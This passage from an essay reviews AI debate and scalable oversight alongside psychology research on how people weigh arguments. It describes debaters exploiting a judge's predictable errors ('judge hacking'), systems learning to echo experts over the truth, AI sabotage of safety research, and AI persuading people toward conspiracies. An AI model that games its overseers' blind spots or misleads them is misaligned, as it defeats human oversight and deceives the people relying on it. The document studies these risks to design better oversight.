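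Now suppose the judge mistakenly believes that the last claim is false. Bob honestly gives the claim a 90% chance of being true, but the judge rules it false, which counts as a probability of zero. Alice gains 0.9 if she said Bob's number was too high and loses 0.9 if she said it was too low. The protocol amplifies a mistaken ruling as much as a correct one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic errors in human input as a problem for future protocols.

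It isn't clear how often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice. They appeared unplanned in early debates between people, but Irving says in forum comments that later experiments have been too small or otherwise too weak to detect them. He also says that the new protocol requires the two debaters to know roughly the same things. If Alice is a much stronger system, she can make arguments Bob can't handle. This is another requirement unrelated to the judge, so if the dishonest side wins in an experiment, we can't tell from that result alone which assumption failed.

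### How a few errors can become many

A judge who is wrong about 1% of small claims could get more than 1% of debates wrong, because a debater chooses which claim to dispute. A debater who wants to win has reason to choose a claim the judge will get wrong. If the disputed claim were picked at random, perhaps about 1% of debates would go wrong.

Suppose an argument contains 100 claims that a dishonest debater could choose to dispute, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about each. The chance that she is right about all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that she is wrong about at least one. To get that chance below 5%, her error rate per claim would have to fall to about one in 2,000.

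This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the debater can tell which claim the judge would get wrong, and that winning on that claim is enough to win the debate. It also treats the judge's errors as independent. If they cluster in a few subjects, most debates would contain no claim to exploit and a few would contain many. But a debater with long experience of human judges may well learn to recognise the claims they get wrong, especially if their errors follow a pattern.

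*Judge hacking* means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. A debater can do this with rhetorical tricks, or in plain language by steering the debate to a question on which the judge is sincerely mistaken. Even a debater that steers towards such questions by chance will win more often, and training will strengthen the habit. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, pressure to satisfy human reviewers concentrates the systems' remaining mistakes among those the reviewers are least likely to catch. The mistakes also tend to be unlike human ones, so reviewers may not know what to look for.

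The other calculation concerns the experts' first opinion on the main question. Suppose, for illustration, that this opinion is right on 95% of questions. When it is right, the honest side wins 97% of debates, and when it is wrong, the honest side wins only 30%. The honest side then wins 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 94% of debates. That rate is high, but the experts would have done slightly better by trusting their first opinion.

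Now consider what a system would learn if it could choose which answer to defend, as in the 2018 design. Here are its chances of winning against an opponent that defends the other answer:

| Answer the system defends | Experts right (95% of questions) | Experts wrong (5%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 97% | 30% | 93.7% |
| The experts' answer | 97% | 70% | 95.7% |

Saying what the experts believe never does worse than telling the truth, and does much better where the experts are mistaken. A system that fully learned this would always agree with the experts. Like a judge who never changes her mind, it would be right on 95% of questions and correct none of the experts' mistakes.

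The difference in reward is only two percentage points, which might be too small to affect training. A general habit of telling the truth might also be easier to learn than a list of exceptions. But "say what the experts believe" is also a simple rule for a system trained on most of what experts have written.

Telling the truth becomes the better strategy once the honest side wins more than half of the debates in which the experts are wrong. Yet raising its win rate in those debates from 30% to 50% would raise its overall win rate only from 93.7% to 94.7%. An experimenter who reports a single win rate for all questions could easily miss a change that reverses what the system learns.

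A judge can also rule reasonably on each piece of evidence and still end up far too confident when she combines her rulings. Suppose that five pieces of evidence each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, their combined ratio is 243, which raises a belief from 5% to 93%. If all five rest on the same mistaken assumption, they count as one piece of evidence, and the belief should rise to only 14%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that debate may not work for some research questions because it has no good way of combining correlated evidence.

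### What would make the judge good enough?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The plan is to train the system by debate to keep its share of bad answers below some limit, and to use it only where that many would do no great harm.

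One of the premises, "good human input", requires that human rulings, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that judges actually receive. The sketch makes this easier to satisfy by leaving out value judgements and keeping to technical questions about AI research, where its authors expect people to be less biased. Such questions still leave room for bias, because a judge who hopes that a safety scheme works is badly placed to rule on an argument that it does. Irving, one of the sketch's authors, remarks in his comments that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, and that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research.

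Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet turn their sketch into a strong argument, but they hope better techniques will change this. Others doubt that methods of this kind will be enough. In August 2026 Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected present human institutions to be unable to align superhuman AI, as gustaf (2026) records in *Transcript*. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

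*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to make debate tolerate some systematic errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, say 1%, but that nobody knows which. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues against it. Bob may replace the human answers to some questions with any answers he likes, provided that his rule for choosing those questions would apply to no more than 1% of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds no matter which 1% of the answers are wrong.

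This gives good protection against false acceptance. If Alice's case for a false claim depends on a few human mistakes, Bob can overrule them. But it also makes false rejection more likely. If a correct argument needs all three of its steps, Bob only has to overrule one. To win, Alice would need several arguments that didn't depend on the same answers. Vos Savant had several, including the table of cases and the classroom trials, but a new result in mathematics may have only one proof. The prover-estimator protocol involves a similar tradeoff because it rejects unstable arguments. Both methods guard against the judge believing a false claim, whereas Sachs disbelieved a true one.

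The 1% error rate also depends on which questions are counted. Judges who are wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask may be wrong on a much larger share of the questions that trained debaters ask them. Irving warns that debaters could learn to concentrate on an "alien distribution" of questions, most of which fall within the bad 1%. Researchers can record the questions in a debate, so they would at least know what judges were being asked, but they would still have to assume something about how often the answers were right.

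Even if everyone agreed on the range of questions, Bob would need to commit to a rule before the debate. Otherwise, he could overrule whatever hurt him. Writing down his decision for every possible question would take too long. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to the same starting state every time, so he can't adjust his answers to suit the debate. The organisers can also test him on sample questions to check that he doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

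A commenter on the post raised a harder problem. The questions relevant to any one debate are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so if Bob knows the topic when he chooses his rule, he could overrule every answer that matters to it and stay well under 1%. In a debate about the Monty Hall problem, he could reject every answer about game-show hosts, and none of vos Savant's arguments would succeed.

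The same discussion also covered how to measure the error rate when the questions people most want to ask have no answer key. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. This would catch mistakes caused by haste or ignorance but miss any the experts share. Another was to raise the permitted fraction until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Its proposer conceded that this wasn't an amazing option, since it bases the figure on how high it can go before progress stops, not on how often people are wrong.

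## Laboratory experiments on whether people accept correct arguments

Psychologists can measure how often people reject a correct argument, at least when the question has a known answer. They have done so for about fifty years, mostly with students and people recruited online, and the results seem to contradict one another. In some experiments, people keep a belief after learning that the experimenter made up the only evidence for it. In others, one student with the right answer persuades the rest of the group, including people who were more confident than she was.

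### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

*Belief perseverance* means keeping a belief after learning that the evidence for it is worthless. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard demonstrated it in 1975 with students who tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Each student judged 25 pairs of notes and was told a score of 24, 17 or 10, which the experimenters had fixed in advance. The experimenter then explained that the scores had nothing to do with the students' answers. Students given high scores still thought that they had done better, and would do better in future, than students given low ones. Observers who had watched the whole session, including the explanation, made the same mistake.

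One explanation is that people look for reasons why a result might be true, and they still have those reasons after the result is discredited. A student who hears that she scored 24 may recall that friends often confide in her, and she still remembers this after learning that the score was invented. Ross and other colleagues later found the same effect with made-up evidence about whether people who enjoy risk make better firefighters.

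The effect depends on what the experimenter tells people when correcting the false feedback. In the 1975 study, students mostly corrected their opinions of themselves if the experimenter also described belief perseverance to them. McFarland, Cheam and Buehler reproduced the effect in 2007, but it largely disappeared when they told people that the test itself was fake, as well as the score. So some of what looked like stubbornness may have been a reasonable response to an incomplete correction. This suggests that the honest side in a debate may not change a judge's mind by discrediting her original evidence if she has since found other reasons for her belief.

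### Rating the evidence by its result

The best-known experiment on biased assimilation, or favouring evidence that agrees with one's views, is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Everyone read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters swapped the methods so that each one supported deterrence for half of the readers. Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed.

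Later experiments have supported the finding of biased ratings more strongly than the finding that people's views move further apart. Lord and colleagues had asked students to report how much their views had changed, instead of comparing their views before and after. Miller and colleagues (1993) used both methods. They again found biased ratings, and some people reported that their views had become more extreme, but the before-and-after comparison showed little sign of this change. Guess and Coppock (2018) ran three large survey experiments, one of them adapted from the capital punishment study. Supporters and opponents generally moved in the direction of the evidence they read, and by similar amounts.

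Political scientists had a similar experience with the *backfire effect*, in which a correction strengthens the false belief it is meant to correct. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that some conservatives became surer that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had not. Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and could not produce the effect. *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, a review by Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), describes widespread failures to reproduce it, even in conditions that should favour it. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that other causes probably explain why political misperceptions last.

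These experiments suggest that judges seldom become surer of a view after hearing a good argument against it, although doing so can be consistent with Bayes' rule. More often, they change their view in the right direction but by too little.

### Rejecting a valid argument because of its conclusion

Unlike disputes about capital punishment, logic problems have answers that can be checked. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave people syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion had to follow if the premises were true. In one valid syllogism, the premises were that no nutritional things are cheap and that some vitamin tablets are cheap, and the conclusion was that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. Most people don't believe that conclusion, even though it follows from the premises. The experimenters varied validity and believability separately.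 The table shows how often people accepted each kind of argument, and the last column divides the first percentage by the second.

| | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusion | 89% | 71% | 1.25 |
| Unbelievable conclusion | 56% | 10% | 5.6 |

People rejected 44% of valid arguments when they found the conclusion unbelievable and 11% when they found it believable. If they had been judges, 44% would be a high rate of *false rejection* (verdicts against a correct answer).

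But the ratios show that people distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones much better when they disbelieved the conclusion. If someone accepts an argument for a conclusion she finds incredible, her acceptance is fairly good evidence that the argument is valid. Her rejection is weak evidence that it is invalid, because people also rejected nearly half of the valid arguments for such conclusions. When the conclusion was believable, acceptance was almost no evidence that the argument was valid.

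Psychologists have reproduced this pattern many times. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann summarise the usual finding that people can tell valid syllogisms from invalid ones, though imperfectly, but are also more likely to call an argument valid if they believe its conclusion. Researchers disagree about the cause. People might reason more carefully when a conclusion looks wrong. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that people reason equally well whether or not a conclusion is believable, but apply a stricter standard before accepting an unbelievable one. A stricter standard would lead people to accept fewer invalid arguments and reject more valid ones, raising the ratio without any better reasoning.

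Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) found that people showed more belief bias when they had to answer quickly. In other experiments, people showed less when the instructions explained in detail what it means for a conclusion to follow.

These participants were told to assume that the premises were true, but a debate judge gets no such instruction. If she finds the conclusion about vitamin tablets absurd, she can reasonably suspect a premise. In this case she would be right, since plenty of nutritious things are cheap. Evans and colleagues measured a narrower mistake, in which people said that a step did not follow when it did.

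Prior beliefs can have more influence on how people judge everyday arguments, because the quality of these arguments is a matter of degree. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, first asked people how far they believed eight claims, then had them rate arguments about those claims. People's existing opinions affected their ratings more than the quality of the arguments did. The replication database FORRT lists one successful replication, with the same lead author. In it, people again preferred arguments that agreed with them, but they also noticed quality, rating good arguments above both inconsistent ones and appeals to authority.

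### Ten cents

Politics might explain some of this resistance, but people can also resist correct arguments about questions that have nothing to do with politics, such as the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the problem is to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

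Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies with 72,310 people, mostly on the bat-and-ball problem, and tried many ways of getting them to notice the mistake. In versions quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), the prices are a hundred times higher, so the tempting answer is $10 and the right one is $5. Most people who were asked to consider whether the answer could be $5 still answered $10. Of those who were told that the answer was $5 and asked to type 5, 23% still got it wrong.

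In another procedure, researchers told people that 10 was incorrect and let them try again. Meyer and Frederick call those who were right at first "reflective", those who then corrected themselves "careless", and those who still couldn't or wouldn't find the answer "hopeless". The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that nearly half of the online participants gave the same wrong answer again.

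Some of these people were surely not paying attention, since those who didn't type a 5 when told to had probably not weighed the evidence and rejected it. Marginal Revolution's reviewer would have liked to see a version that paid people for correct answers. The hints also identified an answer as right or wrong without explaining why.

In CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, Meyer describes a further experiment whose result is harder to explain by inattention. One group read that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10. Another group tried to solve the problem themselves, and most of them came up with the same prices. The experimenters then asked everyone whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone who had only read the prices said yes, but three quarters of those who had come up with them did. They could presumably subtract 10 from 100, so producing the answer seems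 to have interfered with checking it.

This matters for settling a debate by splitting it into small steps, because that method relies on the judge getting the last step right. A judge who has already committed to an answer may misjudge even a step as small as subtracting 10 from 100, though she would have judged it correctly if she had seen it before committing.

### How one person can convince a group

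The evidence on the other side comes mainly from people solving puzzles together. In the *Wason selection task*, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. The right choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

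People working alone solve the Wason selection task 10% to 20% of the time. In Moshman and Geil (1998), between 70% and 80% of people solved it after discussing it in small groups. With five people in a group, the chance that at least one of them would have solved it alone is between 41% and 67%. That range is below the groups' success rate, so some groups probably worked out the answer together instead of learning it from a member who already knew it. Later experiments, including one by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), also found large gains from discussion. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* that most people, including specialists, expect discussion to help much less with this task than it does.

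Psychologists say "truth wins" when a group adopts the correct answer once one member understands the problem. That member may persuade the others simply by sounding confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this possibility in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* by presenting arguments in print, without a speaker. They gave 42 students in Paris three puzzles, including the bat and ball. After answering each puzzle, the students read a short argument by an earlier participant for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. The arguments contained no phrases that signal confidence or doubt, such as "obviously" or "I guess".

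When students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, they changed their minds 45% of the time. No student with a right answer changed it after reading an argument for a wrong one. In a second experiment, the most confident participants were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. When adults and ten-year-olds discussed problems in groups, whoever had the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. Many of those who were convinced could then solve new problems of the same kind, so they had understood the argument, not just gone along with it.

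Groups sometimes follow their more confident member even when that member is wrong. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in 7 of the 12 cases where it was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) also found that confidence mattered more than correctness once discussion began, partly because people who were alone in having the right answer, and unsure of it, kept quiet.

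Trouche and colleagues suspect that some of those quiet people had guessed. A person can pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question without being able to defend it, so we shouldn't expect them to win an argument. Their own experiments avoided this problem by using open questions or checking each person's written reasons. This is a fair reply, but it limits the finding to people who can explain why they are right. For example, Vazsonyi knew the answer to the Monty Hall problem but not the reason, and he failed to persuade Erdős.

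Correct arguments face a harder test when the majority is wrong. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, ran such a test with 226 first-year students in 12 groups, averaging 19 students. The students worked alone for about five minutes on the bat and ball problem and on a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John, who isn't married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

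Half of the groups then discussed the puzzles with their neighbours, trying to find an answer the whole room could agree on. The other half could only look at their neighbours' answers in silence. Correct answers spread through the groups that talked and spread little or not at all through the silent ones. In further experiments, people who had been persuaded passed the argument on to others, who passed it on again, and it remained just as persuasive. The correct answer did not spread better when people knew that many others held it, and it spread only slightly better when they knew that an authority held it.

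These results are encouraging for debate, because the correct answer started as a minority view and won on its merits. But the conditions were more favorable than those of a debate. Everybody wanted the right answer, and the people who argued for the wrong one, 10 cents, believed it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion improves reasoning when people disagree but share an interest in getting the answer right. The two sides in a debate disagree, but one of them gains if the judge gets the answer wrong, and it can prepare an argument for 10 cents far better than any student's.

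### Arguing with an AI about conspiracies

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether arguments also work on beliefs that people care about more than the answers to puzzles. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against each participant's account for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

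The argument lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did in the first study (774 participants) and by 12.3 points more in the second, on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The first study's participants had not returned to their old beliefs two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and their belief did not fall, but they were too few to show much about how well people resist arguments against the truth.

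Participants moved in the right direction, but most did not change sides. In the first study, 27% of the people who argued with the model ended below the midpoint of the scale. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment and found that average belief fell from about 80 to 70 in one study and to 66 in another. In those studies, 17% and 23% of the people who began above the midpoint ended below it. For a single person, a fall from 80 to 66 would correspond to an argument with a likelihood ratio of about 2. That is a large change for an eight-minute conversation with a committed believer, but judges in a debate have to name a winner, and roughly four in five of these people would still have named the wrong one.

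The 2026 experiments also changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate or halving the length of the AI's messages. These comparisons could only have detected large effects. But when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. People seem to have responded to the evidence, or at least to something that looked like evidence.

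### Persuasion without truth

The same techniques also work for falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI systems argue both for and against conspiracy theories. They concluded that people are not inherently less susceptible to a misleading AI than to an informative one. The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against conspiracies more often produced very large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the harm. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. In a debate, the dishonest side would not follow that instruction unless someone could enforce it.

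AI systems are also now more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with a range of human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Each persuader argued for a position on British policy in a text conversation with a member of the public. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position they heard, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

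The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false information they had heard.

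Policy positions have no agreed correct answer, so these results don't show whether a persuader who moved someone by ten points moved them toward the truth or away from it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading offers little protection in a debate, because the judge gives her verdict straight away.

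In these conversations, though, nobody was there to point out the false claims. An opponent in a debate could do that, but 37 claims are a lot to answer, and some answers would lead to disputes over facts the judge can't check. A strict word limit would help the honest side by forcing a dishonest opponent to rely on fewer claims.

### Why the results differ

The puzzles have answers that one person can demonstrate to another. In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out what this requires. The group must agree on a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Whoever has the answer must be able and willing to explain it, and the others must know enough to recognise that it is right. Most of the resistance experiments fail at least one of these conditions. Nobody could demonstrate the effect of capital punishment from two invented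 studies, and Meyer and Frederick's hints didn't explain anything.

*Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* gives a reason why this should matter. It describes plausibility checking, the habit of rejecting claims more strongly the more they clash with what one already believes. The habit protects people from liars, but it also makes them reject surprising truths. A good argument overcomes it by showing that the surprising conclusion follows from things the listener already accepts. Without such an argument, the listener can judge the claim only by her prior beliefs and her trust in the speaker.

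Yet a demonstration isn't always enough. Both sets of experiments used the bat-and-ball problem. Meyer and Frederick found that nearly half of the people online repeated their wrong answer after hearing that it was wrong. Trouche and colleagues found that a correct printed argument changed a wrong answer 45% of the time. These results are partly the same, though one is reported as a failure and the other as a success. The results differed more when people discussed the problem in groups, where a member with the right answer nearly always persuaded the others.

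Discussion may help people accept correct arguments because they can say where they are stuck, which they can't do when reading alone. However, in the conspiracy experiments, a single message from the AI had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Each participant had already written out their reasons, and the AI had read them before it wrote its message. So the important thing may be that the person arguing knows what the listener is thinking, whether from a conversation or from a statement beforehand. That would fit the trial debate described by Irving and Askell, in which the honest debater lost because he had no idea what the judge had misunderstood. It also suggests an easy improvement to debate, having the judge write down her reasons before the debaters begin.

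People may also have an argument for the wrong answer. Anyone who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem can add up the prices and see at once that the answer is wrong. Sachs could have checked his answer to the Monty Hall problem only by playing the game many times. He had a plausible argument for even odds, and he had to find the flaw in it before he could give it up. People seldom have to do this in the laboratory puzzles, so the success rates there probably overstate how often an honest debater would persuade a judge.

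Arguments reduce a belief somewhat less when it matters more to the person. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, the effect was smaller among people who said the theory was important to their worldview, but even at the highest level of importance, belief fell by about 6 points more than in the control group. In the 2026 replication, belief fell by 9.8 points among people who rated their theory very important and 14.7 among everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Having heard counterarguments before made no detectable difference, but people who remembered those counterarguments as weak changed their belief less. An expert who has already dismissed several bad proofs of a claim may similarly be harder to persuade with a correct one.

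Even the most confident participants had little to lose by changing their minds. They answered anonymously and never had to defend their answers to colleagues. Those who answered 10 cents had believed it for only a minute or two, and people who get the problem wrong typically report confidence a little above 80%. Someone who is 80% sure needs an argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 to reach even odds, while a judge who is 99% sure needs a ratio of 99. A professional judge may also have published the answer she is being asked to give up.

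## Experiments and surveys with experts

An expert judge knows more than the students in those experiments, so she should find a correct argument easier to follow. But she also has better reasons to trust her first answer and more practice at defending it. Expertise could therefore make people either more or less open to a correct argument for a conclusion they dislike. Few researchers have tested this directly. In many studies, nobody challenged the experts' opinions, and in others the experts received an answer without reasons. A debate judge hears reasons, so the closest evidence comes from studies in which experts read an argument.

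### How well experts know when they might be wrong

An overconfident judge should be easier to persuade than her stated prior implies, so it matters how well *calibrated* experts are, meaning how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) gave 40 questions to 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half and inexperienced on the other. For each question, participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. When the answer was a percentage, the experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the answer was a quantity, such as the number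 of undergraduates, the figures were 43% and 36%.

The experts did know more, since the middle of their range was closer to the truth on both kinds of question. But on the percentage questions they also gave narrower ranges, so their ranges did not contain the truth much more often. McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to another 136 students, who did not expect this result and guessed that experts' ranges would contain the truth 75% of the time.

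Nobody in this experiment argued with the experts, so it shows only what they would believe at the start of a debate. A typical expert would give a combined probability of 10% to all the numbers outside her range, though the true number fell there more than half the time. Some of those misses were presumably narrow, and a number slightly outside the range is easier to accept than a proof that one's answer is backwards.

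Doctors' confidence seems to depend little on how hard a case is. In a 2013 study, 118 American general internists diagnosed four written cases, reading the patient's history first, then the results of the examination and general tests. They got 55% of the easier cases right and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so a doctor who was sure of a wrong diagnosis was less likely to look for evidence against it. These doctors saw evidence but no argument for a diagnosis. A debate would at least show a judge the opposing evidence even if she didn't ask for it.

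The wider medical literature is more mixed. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviewed 77 studies and found little evidence of good calibration at any level of experience, though some studies reported too little confidence rather than too much. Experience did have two benefits that would matter in a debate. Experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence, and they were less likely to treat neutral information as support for the diagnosis they already favoured.

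According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, large amounts of practice with immediate and unambiguous feedback reduce overconfidence, but life rarely provides such feedback. McKenzie and colleagues mention an experiment in which auditors received detailed training and could revise their answers. Their 98% ranges contained the true account balance 93% of the time. A judge who rules on open research questions may wait years to find out whether a verdict was correct, or never find out.

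### Fifteen experts and fewer than two independent opinions

A panel of experts can't correct a mistake that its members share. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) measured how much the mistakes of a group of real experts overlapped.

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and counts how many in each group buy something or sign up. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience running such tests, looked at screenshots from 50 real tests and predicted which version had won. The original page had won half of the tests and the new version the other half, so random guessing would score about 50%. The practitioners scored 48.5% overall and 49.3% on the predictions they were most confident about. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

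Had the practitioners been guessing at random, they would have disagreed with one another about half the time. In fact they agreed far more often than that. A standard formula converts such agreement into an effective number of independent opinions:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With 15 people and a correlation of 0.54, the effective number of independent opinions is about 1.8. Adding more practitioners of the same kind would hardly raise it, since even a thousand would give only about 1.9.

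The AI models that Dooskin tested had a similar problem. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two models scored 0.74 with each other but only about 0.2 with the real results. Two AI panels cast all 36 of their votes for an interactive sign-up process over the plain form that had actually won. Dooskin attributes this to practitioners and models having absorbed the same folk wisdom about what makes a good web page. If so, replacing a human judge with a model trained on what experts have written could preserve the experts' mistake.

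Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells predictions of this kind, and the paper labels the result for human experts exploratory. With 50 tests, the practitioners' real accuracy could be anywhere from about 38% to 58%. They also saw only two pictures and no argument, so the experiment doesn't show that they would resist a good explanation. The pictures may not contain enough information for anyone to pick the winner. Still, the experiment shows that agreement among experts can be a poor guide to whether they know the answer, which matters to anyone who plans to choose a panel of judges or trust a unanimous one.

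### The same methods with an unwelcome result

Reviewers for scientific journals are more like debate judges, because they read an author's reasons and then recommend a verdict. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent versions of an invented manuscript to 75 reviewers for a journal of behavioural psychology and received 67 reviews. The manuscript described an experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Behavioural psychologists used rewards in their work and mostly denied this effect. Every version had the same introduction and methods. In one version, the results supported the behaviourists. In another, Mahoney swapped the curves for two groups of children so that the results contradicted them. A third version left the results out.

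All versions also contained a mistake Mahoney had not intended. The text said eight children had been divided into groups of three, which is impossible. The versions with results also included tabulated data for 12 children. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 and the share of reviewers who noticed the mistake.

| Results in the manuscript | Rating of the methods | Recommendation | Noticed the mistake |
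|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the behaviourists | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contradicted the behaviourists | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| Left out | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |

Reviewers who disliked the results were much more likely to find a real mistake, which may justify some of the difference in their ratings of the methods. Their bias was in how hard they looked for mistakes. Similarly, the students told valid syllogisms from invalid ones better when they disbelieved the conclusion. In a debate, a judge with this bias would examine the honest side's argument closely if she disliked its conclusion. That does limited harm if the argument is sound, but she might miss a flaw in the dishonest side's reply because she agrees with it.

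The reviewers who saw no results were about as generous as those who saw welcome ones. This suggests that reviewers penalised unwelcome results more than they rewarded welcome ones, though each group had only about 13 people. Mahoney also wrote two versions with ambiguous results and opposite discussion sections, one arguing that rewards had reduced the children's interest and the other that they had not. The choice of discussion made no clear difference, so in this study the author's interpretation mattered less than the data. Reviewers of both versions usually recommended rejection.

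Jonathan Koehler ran a similar experiment in 1993 with scientists on both sides of a more heated dispute, over extrasensory perception. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he sent questionnaires to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% respectively replied. Each scientist judged a report of an invented telepathy experiment, which was either well or badly designed and whose result either supported telepathy or did not. Both groups rated reports more highly when the results agreed with their views. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, notes that the effect was stronger among the sceptics, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weak. In their written comments, the sceptics were less critical of the well-designed experiment than of the badly designed one, while the parapsychologists were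 equally critical of both.

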